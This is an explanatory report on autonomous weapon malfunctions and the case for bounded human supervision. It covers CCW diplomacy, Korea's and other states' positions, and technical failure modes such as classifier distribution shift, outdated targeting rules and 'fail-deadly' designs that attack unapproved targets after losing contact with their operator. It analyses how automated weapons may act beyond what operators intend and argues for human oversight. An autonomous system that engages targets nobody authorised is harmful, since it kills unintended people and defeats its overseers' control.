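# Malfunction in autonomous weapons and the case for human supervision

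## What is an autonomous weapon, and what counts as a malfunction?

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Some, such as the naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles, have been in service for decades. Governments have argued for more than ten years about whether to restrict or ban these weapons. One objection, raised by the Republic of Korea and other states, is that they may malfunction and attack the wrong people. How strong that objection is depends partly on what "autonomous" and "malfunction" mean, and people use both words in more than one way.

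A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does, regardless of how it looks. For example, a gun on a tower might guard the fence around a military base. A camera and a heat sensor scan the ground beyond the fence, a computer compares their readings with a stored description of an intruder, and a motor aims the barrel. Whether this gun is an autonomous weapon depends on what the soldier in the control room has to do before it fires.

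### Approving, supervising, or arriving too late

Suppose first that the soldier approves each attack. The computer finds a figure near the fence, aims the gun and sends a picture to the control room, but the gun does not fire until the soldier presses the trigger. Because a person has selected the target, the gun is not an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous. Under the 2012 version of its main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, such a weapon on an unmanned platform must not begin to select targets by itself if the platform loses its communications link. By the same rule, the gun on the tower would have to hold its fire if someone cut its cable.

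The approval has to be real, though. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's summary of governments' views, records several states as insisting that nominal human input is not enough, meaning input that makes no material difference to which target the weapon selects or attacks. A soldier who presses the trigger at every prompt without looking at the picture comes close to giving only nominal input.

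Now suppose that the gun fires by itself ten seconds after it finds a figure, unless the soldier presses a stop button. The soldier watches and can prevent an attack, but no longer has to approve one. This gun is an autonomous weapon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the 2023 version of the US directive, which defines autonomous weapons as those that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. People who recommend supervision are therefore recommending a way to use autonomous weapons.

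If the delay is only half a second, nobody can stop the first burst. The stop button still works, but the soldier needs a few seconds to notice the figure, judge who it is and press the button, which at best prevents the second burst. A slow video link has the same effect, as does a duty roster that gives one soldier forty guns to watch. Over a single night, a gun that a person could stop can become one that nobody can stop, without any change to its parts. Writers on the subject often describe these arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The terms are useful, but they don't show how much the ability to intervene depends on a few seconds.

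### How far the definition reaches

States discuss these definitions mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), where government delegations work on possible rules. The GGE agreed on elements of a possible instrument in September 2026. According to Anews, a review conference has since given it a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 but did not settle whether the result will be legally binding.

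The September text contains a definition, which diplomats prefer to call a characterisation. Until then, states had no agreed definition. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it in full. In substance, it describes one or more weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

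According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates shortly before the group adopted its report that a system counts as an autonomous weapon because of what it is capable of doing, not because of its primary function or the purpose of its design. On that reading, a tower gun that can be switched between requiring human approval and firing by itself is an autonomous weapon even when it is set to require approval, although the chair did not discuss such a case.

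Somebody always tells the weapon what to look for, but this alone does not make the attack a human choice. The GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier draft, states that a weapon still falls within the definition when an operator sets the parameters of its targets. In September the chair distinguished between two situations. Personnel who have identified a particular enemy formation themselves have determined the specific group of targets, whereas a weapon that is given a category and left to pick out the members counts as autonomous. For example, an officer might enter the category "anyone who crosses the fence after dark" without knowing who will cross, when, or whether anyone will.

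Defined this way, the class is very large. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the American wording and similar definitions the "standard view", which includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals, and even landmines. They think it is too broad for most purposes. Several governments, in their submissions to the Secretary-General, also asked for a narrower class. They wanted to exclude certain air and missile defences on the grounds that these are defensive, that their algorithms follow fixed rules rather than probabilities, and that armed forces have used them for decades without legal controversy. Britain for a time used a much narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

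The broad definition is better for studying malfunction because a weapon that follows a simple rule, without any artificial intelligence, can shoot the wrong person just as a sophisticated one can. Leaving out air defences would also mean ignoring decades of experience. Hall (2017) wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* as an analyst for the US Joint Staff and did not want a ban. He still concluded from the record of defensive systems that they need safeguards against civilian casualties, premature fire and fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces).

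The GGE's phrase "operating together" is looser than the "functionally integrated" of earlier drafts, which tied each component to the working of the weapon. EJIL: Talk! argues that the new phrase may cover parts of a sensor network merely because they could feed data into an attack, though the chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. Suppose the tower gun also receives pictures from a camera on the next tower. Lawyers may disagree about whether that camera is part of the weapon, but the gun may fire because of a false reading from it, so any search for sources of malfunction has to include the camera.

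### Broken parts, faulty code and wrong specifications

Lundgren and Wood point out that a definition based on what a weapon can do, read strictly, excludes a weapon that has temporarily lost the ability to select and engage targets properly. A rule about autonomous weapons would then stop applying just when it was most needed. They add the words "if properly functioning" to their own definition, so that a gun that normally selects its own targets is still an autonomous weapon when it malfunctions. A court might well reach that result without the extra words, but including them does no harm.

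The gun can malfunction in several ways. A part may break. For example, a relay in the firing circuit may stick, so that the gun keeps firing after the computer signals it to stop. The software may also depart from its specification, the written description of what it must do. Suppose the specification requires the gun to ignore everyone on the base's side of the fence, but a programmer has reversed a sign in the coordinates. The gun will then fire at people on the base's side and ignore those on the far side.

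The remaining case is harder to classify. The gun is specified to fire on any upright, warm, moving shape that crosses the fence between dusk and dawn. The code implements this correctly, and every part works. One night a fire breaks out in a nearby village, families run towards the base for shelter, and the gun shoots them. The people who wrote the specification had not considered that civilians might cross the fence at night to escape danger.

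Engineers distinguish verification, which in Hall's usage concerns whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which concerns whether it operates as intended. Verification could find the reversed sign, because the code doesn't match the specification, but it could not find the fault that killed the villagers, because there the code does match. Only validation could find that fault, and only if someone thought to test the gun's response to a crowd of frightened civilians.

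In one common usage, to malfunction is to depart from the design, so the gun did not malfunction when it shot the villagers. The American directive uses the word even more narrowly. Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* quotes its list of the causes of "failure", which includes "malfunctions" alongside human error, software coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The 2023 revision repeats such a list, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023). In this usage all of these are failures, but even the reversed sign is not a malfunction.

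There is a decent argument for using "malfunction" narrowly. If the word covers every regrettable attack, it no longer helps anyone work out what to repair. The broad usage may also shift blame from the people responsible to the machine. A commander who put that gun beside a village made a bad decision, and saying that the gun malfunctioned sounds like an excuse for it.

But the narrow usage makes the objection to these weapons look easier to answer than it is. If only broken parts count, spare circuits and good maintenance will steadily shrink the problem, as they have in other machines. Neither of these, nor more careful programming, fixes a wrong specification. The distinction makes no difference to the villagers and very little to the soldier at the screen, because the barrel swings towards people nobody meant to shoot and the soldier has the same few seconds to intervene whatever the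 cause.

This report therefore uses "malfunction" broadly, to mean any behaviour of a weapon that its designers or users did not intend, whether it comes from a broken part, a software fault or a situation that the design did not foresee. This definition does not change the commander's responsibility. It can also cover behaviour caused by enemy deception, such as a gun firing on a passing ambulance because an enemy has fed it a false signal. Hall remarks that machines can be deceived in ways that people cannot, because machines lack common sense and a general frame of reference against which to check faulty data.

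An unintended engagement, unlike a malfunction, is an attack on a person or object that the human operators did not mean to attack. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A gun that jams has malfunctioned without attacking anyone. If a soldier enters the wrong line for the fence, the gun may kill a farmer in his own field while working exactly as the soldier set it. The American directive reasonably counts that sort of human error as a failure, but it is not a malfunction of the weapon.

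### Reliability and safety

A weapon's reliability is how often it does its task, and its safety is how seldom it harms people or things that nobody intended it to attack. It helps to keep the two ideas separate, though diplomatic texts tend to conflate them. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to keep a requirement that the functions which identify, select and engage targets be "adequately predictable and reliable", and reliable identification presumably also means leaving bystanders alone. The final text dropped its references to predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

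Some invented figures for the tower gun show why. Suppose it reliably fires on armed intruders, hitting the trigger for 99 of every 100, but also fires on 1 of every 100 harmless people who come near the fence. If 10 intruders and 5,000 harmless people (shepherds, children, soldiers returning from patrol) come near in a year, the gun will fire on about 10 intruders and 50 harmless people. About five of every six people it fires on will be harmless, which the 99 per cent figure doesn't show because it covers only intruders.

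The engineers could instead make the description of an intruder so strict that the gun fires on none of the 5,000 and on only 4 of the 10 intruders. That gun is unreliable but safe, at least for the people outside the fence. The soldiers inside rely on it for protection, so its failures to fire put them at risk, and with an air-defence weapon such a failure can lead to many deaths. With the same sensors and software, a stricter description usually makes a weapon safer but less reliable, and a looser one does the reverse. Better sensors can improve both, so a weapon described as "more reliable" may have better sensors, or it may have a looser description that makes it less safe.

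### Bounded supervision

The American directive is designed to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Better parts and code make failures rarer. Other measures are meant to reduce the consequences of the failures that still occur, and the most important of these is a human supervisor who works within set limits.

Bounded supervision is a working term for an arrangement in which a person monitors the weapon and can stop it, and someone has limited its targets, area, running time and number of attacks beforehand. No treaty uses the phrase, but similar measures appear in existing documents. In the United Nations report, states say humans should retain the ability to limit the types of target, to restrict the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and to interrupt or deactivate the system, among other things. The GGE's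 2023 report called on states to limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for weapons that complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that otherwise break it off or seek further input from the operator.

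"Bounded supervision" is narrower than "meaningful human control", the phrase diplomats use for enough human say over an attack to make it lawful and to leave someone answerable for it. That phrase has no agreed definition, and the Secretary-General's summary includes the view that it is not a useful focus. Bounded supervision refers only to an arrangement that an inspector could check for, not to whether an attack is lawful.

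The gun on the tower might be allowed to fire only at people within fifty metres of the fence, between eight in the evening and four in the morning, and no more than twice before it stops and waits for the soldier, who has a live picture and a stop button throughout. If the soldier falls asleep and the limits hold, the gun can attack twice at most. If the limits are wrong because a footpath to the village runs through the fifty metres, only the soldier can save the people on the path, and only if the gun waits long enough before firing for the soldier to stop it.

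## What does the Republic of Korea argue, and who agrees or disagrees?

In April 2015, at the second CCW meeting of government experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the Republic of Korea said it was wary of fully autonomous weapons that "remove meaningful human control from the operation loop". It cited the "risk of malfunctioning", a possible gap in accountability, and ethical concerns. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, quoted the passage in a letter to Korea's foreign minister. Korea probably made the statement in the general debate on 13 April, since Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists it among that day's speakers.

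The need for "meaningful human control" over targeting and attack decisions had already come to the fore at the first meeting, in May 2014, according to Stop Killer Robots (2015), the same coalition under its shorter name. Korea did not coin the phrase, but it added a practical reason for wanting such control. However, "wary" is a mild word, and the quoted passage contains no call for a ban.

Korea's three reasons are largely independent. If engineers could build a tower gun that never malfunctioned, the first reason would disappear, but someone might still think it wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. The accountability gap is more closely related to malfunction, because when a gun shoots a villager nobody meant to attack, a court may struggle to find anyone with criminal intent.

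### The argument step by step

In the quoted passage, Korea did not explain how a malfunction would lead to harm or how human control would prevent it. The argument below is the fullest version that fits Korea's words, extended to bounded supervision.

1. Autonomous weapons will sometimes malfunction in use, however carefully their makers build and test them.
2. Some of these malfunctions will cause unintended engagements, and people will die whom nobody meant to attack.
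3. A person who monitors the weapon and can stop it will prevent some of these engagements or cut them short.
4. Limits set beforehand on the weapon's targets, area, running time and number of attacks will reduce the harm that this person fails to prevent.
5. Supervision and limits will not cost more lives than they save, for instance by making a defence too slow.

If all five premises are true, armed forces should not use autonomous weapons without a supervisor and limits. Korea supplied only the first premise and a version of the conclusion. The fourth premise comes from later papers, including one that Korea helped to write.

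Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, because all machines sometimes malfunction. But without the other premises, it gives little support for human supervision. An artillery shell with a faulty fuse can also kill people nobody meant to attack, yet governments don't ask for someone to supervise each shell in flight. One difference is that a tower gun selects targets repeatedly. The fault that made it shoot one villager may make it shoot another, and a person who notices the first mistake may be able to prevent the next.

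The premise that a supervisor can stop the weapon is much easier to doubt. A supervisor could not stop at least the first burst from the tower gun that fires half a second after it finds a figure. The premise also fails if the supervisor sees the same misleading picture as the computer and reaches the same wrong conclusion.

The last premise is easy to overlook because a stop button seems to have no drawbacks. Suppose the gun that fires on about 10 intruders and 50 harmless people a year has a supervisor, who stops 40 of the attacks on harmless people but also, by mistake, one of the attacks on intruders. Most people would gladly accept that on a quiet border. But on a warship, the one mistaken stop might let through a missile that kills two hundred sailors, so the same supervisor could do more harm than good. The argument therefore can't be equally strong for every weapon, even if every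 premise holds for some of them.

### From wariness to a list of measures

In March 2023 Korea joined Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in submitting a much longer text, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), to the GGE. Poland later became a sponsor. The sponsors wanted to clarify what international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, already requires of people who use these weapons. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The sponsors stated in the final article that their text creates no new legal obligations.

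Under the March 2023 version, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, or to carry out attacks for which no commander or operator would be responsible. They may develop other autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control the effects as far as the law requires in the circumstances. Developers should test the weapons rigorously and consider ways to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operation, such as munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves. They should also consider how to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

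The articles address malfunction without using the word. The preamble acknowledges risks of "unintended engagements". A weapon has to perform with "adequate reliability" for its users to direct force at the targets they intend. Whether a soldier may lawfully rely on an autonomous function may depend on how well the soldier can expect it to perform, what the alternatives are, and how urgent the situation is.

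Suppose the base commander knows that the tower gun fires on 1 in 100 harmless people who come near. Under the draft articles, the commander would consider how many people are likely to pass, how much danger the gun poses to them, and how much it protects the base. The commander might switch the gun off when villagers walk to their fields, put up warning signs, or post a soldier at the screen. The sponsors mention this kind of monitoring among the precautions that a commander "may include". They also want operators to have controls that are easy to understand. But no article requires a person who can stop the gun while it is running. The joint paper treats the risk of malfunction as something for a commander to weigh, whereas in 2015 Korea had cited it as a reason to be wary of removing human control at all.

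In May 2024 Korea sent its views on autonomous weapons to the UN Secretary-General, who published them in a report with those of other governments. Korea wrote that the joint paper defined its basic position well. It supported the "two-tier approach", under which states prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. Its submission acknowledged concerns about "possible negative consequences" of autonomous weapons but did not mention malfunction. Korea also thought that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances.

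Korea also wrote that a degree of human involvement is "not necessarily a requirement" for complying with IHL, and that the need for it depends on the case. To reduce risks, it asked for training, a responsible chain of human command and control across the weapon's entire life cycle, and safeguards such as data protection. It also wanted states to share what they learned about reducing risks. The chain of command includes the officer who approves the gun's design and the one who decides where to put it, but it is unclear whether it includes a soldier with a stop button.

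The sentence about human involvement appears to conflict with the GGE's earlier consensus conclusions. In 2019 the group called human judgement "essential" to ensuring that states use these weapons lawfully, and Korea and its co-sponsors reprinted that conclusion in an annex to the draft articles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) quotes the group's 2023 report as confirming that control is "needed to uphold compliance with international law". Korea may have used "involvement" to mean taking part in the attack itself, in which case human judgement could come earlier, when a commander chooses the place and the hours. That reading makes Korea's position consistent, but it also means Korea thinks the law may allow the tower gun to run with nobody at the screen.

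Korea's next two papers do not discuss malfunction or human control. The Republic of Korea (2024) told the CCW's annual meeting that November that the chair's draft text had been "highly valuable and constructive", and that the GGE was the most appropriate forum for rules. A year later, the Republic of Korea (2025) urged the group to redouble its efforts to build consensus and warned against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". Both papers are short and deal with the convention as a whole, including unpaid contributions, so the omission of malfunction is weak evidence that Korea changed its mind.

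Korea's position has loosened since 2015 but has not reversed. The 2015 statement concerned what is wise, while the 2024 submission mainly concerned what the law requires. A government can believe that the law permits an unsupervised gun and still be reluctant to use one, and Korea has not withdrawn its concern about malfunction in any of these papers. Still, more than its emphasis has changed. Korea once gave the loss of meaningful human control as its reason for caution, and it now stresses that human involvement may be unnecessary, at least for legal purposes.

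Korea could sponsor the joint paper and still use the phrase "meaningful human control". Britain, another sponsor, told the Secretary-General that human involvement must result in "meaningful human control" sufficient to satisfy its policies, ethical principles and legal obligations. The United States, also a sponsor, said that it does not use such terms in its own policies. The two governments could therefore sign the same articles while disagreeing about the idea Korea had started with.

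Korea has also kept working on military AI more generally. In November 2024, a UN General Assembly committee adopted a resolution that Korea had submitted with the Netherlands. Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described it as the first UN resolution specifically on military AI (*ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted*, 2024).

### Korea's sentry guns

Korea has a practical interest in these rules. It faces North Korea across a heavily guarded border, and Korean companies have built guns similar to the one on the tower. In the 2000s, Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun with cameras and heat sensors that can detect and track people. DoDAAM later built the Super aEgis II, a larger turret that carries a heavy machine gun and can also detect and track people by itself.

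Published accounts of the SGR-A1 disagree on whether it can fire without a soldier's approval. If it can, it counts as an autonomous weapon in any mode under the GGE chair's reading. But the mode in use matters more to the soldier in the control room and to anyone walking near the fence. An army can change that mode without buying a new gun, so an outsider can't tell from the model how much human control there is.

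Defensive guns of this kind may help to explain why Korea, though wary, never called for a general ban. In 2018 it told the GGE that governments should not ignore the role of defensive autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *Republic of Korea*. It also wanted IHL to apply to the development and use of all weapons, including autonomous ones. Its defence ministry planned to spend 21.9 trillion won (about 18.7 billion dollars) over five years on developing new weapons and military technology, though that sum covers far more than autonomy.

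The campaigners' letter of the same year arose from another Korean project. KAIST, a science and technology university, had opened a research centre with the defence company Hanwha Systems to work on military uses of AI, including command systems and object tracking and recognition. The campaign had seen reports that the centre intended to develop fully autonomous weapons. It asked the minister to clarify this and to explain how Korea would keep human control over individual attacks, and quoted Korea's own 2015 warning in support. The letter is not evidence that the centre was building such weapons, but it shows why a government that researches military AI may later find a broad warning about malfunction inconvenient.

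### States that share the worry

Other states shared Korea's concern about technical failure. According to the Secretary-General's summary in the United Nations report, several states were concerned about hardware and software malfunctions, malicious cyberactivity, and decisions based on wrong or misinterpreted information. At least one government thought that using AI in a weapon's critical functions could make unintended outcomes more likely. Several states also feared that unpredictable weapons could escalate a conflict, including when machines on opposing sides react to each other.

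Serbia's 2024 submission comes closest to Korea's 2015 argument. Serbia warned that enemies could hack these weapons and that software and hardware anomalies, "inherent in mass production", would occur. It said that establishing who was responsible in such cases would be practically impossible. It wanted states either to prohibit the weapons or to restrict their production and monitor their use.

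Serbia did not spell out that mass production affects hardware and software differently. If a factory fits a bad relay to one gun in a thousand, the other 999 still work. But if a programmer reverses a sign in the tower gun's coordinates and the army installs that software on two hundred towers, all two hundred guns will treat the people on the base's side as targets. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. An alert soldier can stop one gun, but to protect people at the other bases, that soldier also has to report the fault, and someone at headquarters has to switch off the other 199 guns before they fire.

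The Republic of Moldova also wanted international limits and prohibitions, but its argument does not depend on malfunction. It wrote that people and states must not hand over decisions to kill to a machine, and that a person should judge every use of lethal force to be legitimate, moral and legal. Read literally, this goes beyond supervision, because the tower gun would have to wait for a soldier to approve each attack. Moldova also feared that commanders could escape a war-crimes charge if an autonomous weapon committed the atrocity. The United Nations listed Moldova, but not Korea, among the 21 sponsors of a draft General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2025.

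The Philippines also asked for meaningful human control, which it described in terms close to bounded supervision. It said people should be able to interrupt or deactivate the weapon and to limit its targets, its area and how long it operates. Its main reason, however, was that it thought autonomous weapons violate human dignity by reducing people to data, an objection that would apply even if the weapons never malfunctioned.

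The Philippines was one of the governments that wanted to exempt automatic air and missile defences, arguing that they only engage hostile aircraft and projectiles that are already approaching. The risk of malfunction makes this exemption hard to defend. That reason holds only if the system identifies aircraft correctly, and a system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one will fire at it.

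Other governments have focused on making the weapons more reliable before they are used. The State of Palestine made reliability and predictability conditions of meaningful human control, and wanted a moratorium on development until states adopted a treaty. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico told the GGE on 2 September 2026 that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat because the systems have cognitive limitations and may have algorithmic bias.

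More than 120 countries support negotiating a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). They have many reasons for doing so, and may not all accept the argument from malfunction. Moldova's and the Philippines' reasons would still apply if engineers solved every technical problem.

### Russia and the United States

Russia opposes new law but accepts much of what bounded supervision would involve. In its submission to the United Nations, it saw no convincing grounds for new limits on these weapons and considered even "rules of conduct" premature. But it called human control over them an important limitation. It said this control could include making the weapons more reliable and fault-tolerant (able to keep working safely when a part fails) and limiting their targets, running time, area and scale. It also wanted operators to monitor the weapons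 continuously and be able to order an emergency end to a mission. These suggestions are in some ways more specific than Korea's in 2024, although Russia would let each government choose its own methods.

Russia's version is considerably weaker because it would allow either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to intervene and deactivate the weapon. If that system is another computer, no person needs to be watching. A second computer could help when a relay sticks or the gun starts firing outside its permitted area. But it would not have helped the families who ran towards the base from the burning village if its designers had given it the same description of an intruder as the gun's.

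Russia also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. This is a fair point, because tired or frightened soldiers do shoot the wrong people, so adding a person does not always make a weapon safer. Russia's own proposals, however, give an operator the power to end a mission in an emergency. The two ideas are compatible if the operator can only stop attacks, because a frightened soldier then cannot start a wrongful one, although that soldier may still switch off a defence that other people need.

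The United States defended autonomy more directly. It told the Secretary-General that states had used weapons that select and engage targets for decades "without legal controversy", and gave the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems as examples. It said "smart" features can make weapons more precise and reduce the risk to civilians. As engineers improve autonomous functions, it expected them to be more appropriate than manual control in more situations. It therefore argued that the right amount of human judgement varies, and that a computer will sometimes perform a function better than a person.

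The United States also wants to reduce unintended engagements. It asks for practical steps in the design, development and deployment of weapons so that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It disagrees with the 2015 Korean statement mainly about the remedy. It thinks a focus on "control" obscures the real problem, which is whether the weapon does what its users intend.

That is a sensible way to describe the problem, and the villagers at the fence would still be dead whether or not someone had "control" in a diplomatic sense. But the American evidence is about a different question from the one Korea raised. A lack of legal controversy does not show that a weapon has had no accidents. A missile that steers itself to its target may well be safer for civilians than an unguided one, but that doesn't show whether a self-firing gun is safer with a supervisor.

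Several opponents of new treaty rules accept parts of the malfunction argument. Australia did not support negotiating a binding instrument in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots (2024), but it co-sponsored the draft articles, which call for rigorous testing. A government can consistently hold that autonomous weapons malfunction, that armed forces should monitor and limit them, and that each state should write its own rules for this. How well this position protects the people near the fence depends on whether those rules require a soldier at the screen and leave enough time to press the button.

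## How do autonomous weapons fail?

An autonomous weapon can fail in several ways between detecting an object and striking it. Some of these failures may happen only once, while others recur whenever the conditions are the same.

Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy enemy tanks in a valley. The drone carries four missiles and can fly for several hours. A camera and a heat sensor scan the ground, and a program called a classifier labels the objects in the pictures. A second program checks anything labelled "tank" against a rule and a map, and the drone fires if both allow the attack. An operator monitors the drone by radio and can call off the attack.

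### Poor pictures and unfamiliar objects

Fog or snow may give the classifier a poor picture. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) measured how weather affects software that looks for drones. It used artificial pictures of the same scenes in clear and bad weather, so that only the weather differed. On average, every kind of bad weather made the software worse, mainly because it missed more drones. In snow and fog, the rate of false detections hardly changed. If the drone over the valley behaved the same way, fog would make it miss more targets but would not make it much more dangerous to civilians.

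Cluttered backgrounds are more worrying. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) studied software that finds drones with heat sensors. The software worked very well against water and sky and worst in urban scenes and in front of buildings. Scenes with buildings also had the highest rate of false detections, partly because the software mistook aircraft for drones. Errors rose when the target was about as warm as its surroundings, although the researchers could not fully separate this effect from other features of the scenes. A tank that has stood all night with its engine off may be as cold as the field around it, and so harder to detect than a tractor that has just stopped work.

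Even a sharp picture may show something the classifier has not met before. Modern classifiers learn from thousands of labelled pictures instead of following written rules, and they can do badly on pictures unlike those. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of publicly available models on 3,316 frames of military footage from Norway and France, some of it with snow, rain or trees in the way. Developers had trained these models on civilian pictures. The task was easier than the drone's, because the models only had to find people and vehicles, and a tank and a family car counted as the same thing. The best model still only approached 30 per cent on average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. (A perfect score is 100 per cent,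 but 30 per cent does not mean that the model found 30 per cent of the vehicles.)

Extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities improved the models' results on aerial footage but worsened them on footage from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that developers still need military pictures for training. A manufacturer with plenty of them would presumably do better, so the study doesn't show that weapons in service perform this badly.

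Accuracy can also vary a lot within a single war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) had a general-purpose model classify military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine, without training it further for the task. It was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. An army that had tested the model only on the first and third videos would not have expected such low accuracy on the second.

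Engineers call this kind of change, between the conditions a system learned from and those it works in, a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several types. Here, *x* is a picture and *y* is what is in it. In a covariate shift, such as snow in the valley, the distribution of pictures, *p*(*x*), changes, but the right label for any given picture, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. In a label shift, the mix of objects, *p*(*y*), changes, but how each kind of object looks, *p*(*x*|*y*), stays the same.

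A label shift can be deadly even if the classifier gets no worse. Suppose a drone's classifier mistakes 1 tractor in 200 for a tank. The expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if 20 tractors pass beneath the drone in winter, but 3 if 600 pass during the harvest.

Software can watch for such shifts and raise an alarm, but the alarm can only protect the farmer if it comes before the missile launches. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that researchers who judge these monitors only on accuracy overlook how long they take.

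A classifier may also learn to rely on an irrelevant feature of its training pictures. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), mentions a possibly apocryphal story about a network that was supposed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Enemies can cause classification errors on purpose with decoys or camouflage, but an ordinary object such as a muddy tractor may also cause one.

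### Wrong rules, old maps and software errors

Even if the classifier correctly labels a bus as a bus, the attack may still go wrong because of the rule for what the drone may attack. The army might let it attack any vehicle on the northern road because only soldiers have used that road since the villagers left. Then the bridge on the southern road closes, and buses full of civilians take the northern one, where the rule still allows the drone to attack them. UNIDIR asks how designers could get a weapon to recognise that it has moved from a setting where it may attack any unidentified vehicle to one where it may not. The map can also be out of date, for example if a hospital has moved into a warehouse still marked as an ammunition store.

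The software that applies the rule will also contain errors. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a think-tank report from the Center for a New American Security, cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lowest of these rates it would contain about 2,000 errors. Most of them would probably never matter. NASA got the errors in the space shuttle's code down to zero, but that code had only about 500,000 lines and took teams of engineers a great deal of work.

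Code can also pass its checks in simulation and then fall short on real equipment. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Marie Farrell and three other computer scientists organised, describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Some of its requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation, but a physical test exposed the hardware's limitations.

Sometimes the machine works but its display misleads the people in charge. Scharre gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, and within eleven seconds the pilots realised they had lost their speed readings. But they then misread what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes their confusion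 partly to poor displays and opaque automation. A similar misunderstanding may have contributed to one of the Patriot air-defence system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. The drone's operator could make a similar mistake if "armed" looked like "standby" on the screen.

### A lost radio link

Hills, a broken antenna or enemy jamming can cut the operator off from the drone. Its designers decide in advance what it will do then, and Scharre distinguishes three options. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and doesn't use lethal force even to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" drone also attacks only approved targets, but may use limited lethal force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" drone goes on to attack new targets that nobody has approved. An enemy who jams the link to a fail-deadly drone therefore cuts off the only person who could have stopped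 a mistaken attack.

Breaking off a mission after a failure can be hard to do safely. The workshop report describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS and the signal may drop out. Its developers wanted it to retrace its path and land by itself after a failure. On the way back, it might hit a wall or a piece of equipment and, in the worst case, cause a fire or an explosion. An armed drone that loses its link also has to land somewhere with its missiles still on board.

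### Interaction with other systems

Two systems can fail together even if each works as designed. Suppose two drones share their reports, and each is more likely to fire at an object that the other has reported. The first wrongly reports a tractor as a possible tank. The second receives the report, lowers its threshold for identifying a tank, and reports one too. The first treats this as independent confirmation and fires. Testing either drone alone would not reveal the problem.

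Opposing systems are even harder to test together, because enemies don't share their software. Scharre compares them to the trading programs involved in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. The causes remain disputed, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, but most analyses agree that automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that stop trading when prices fall too fast, but there is no regulator to stop the fighting when two armies' drones start shooting at each other.

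### Random failures and shared flaws

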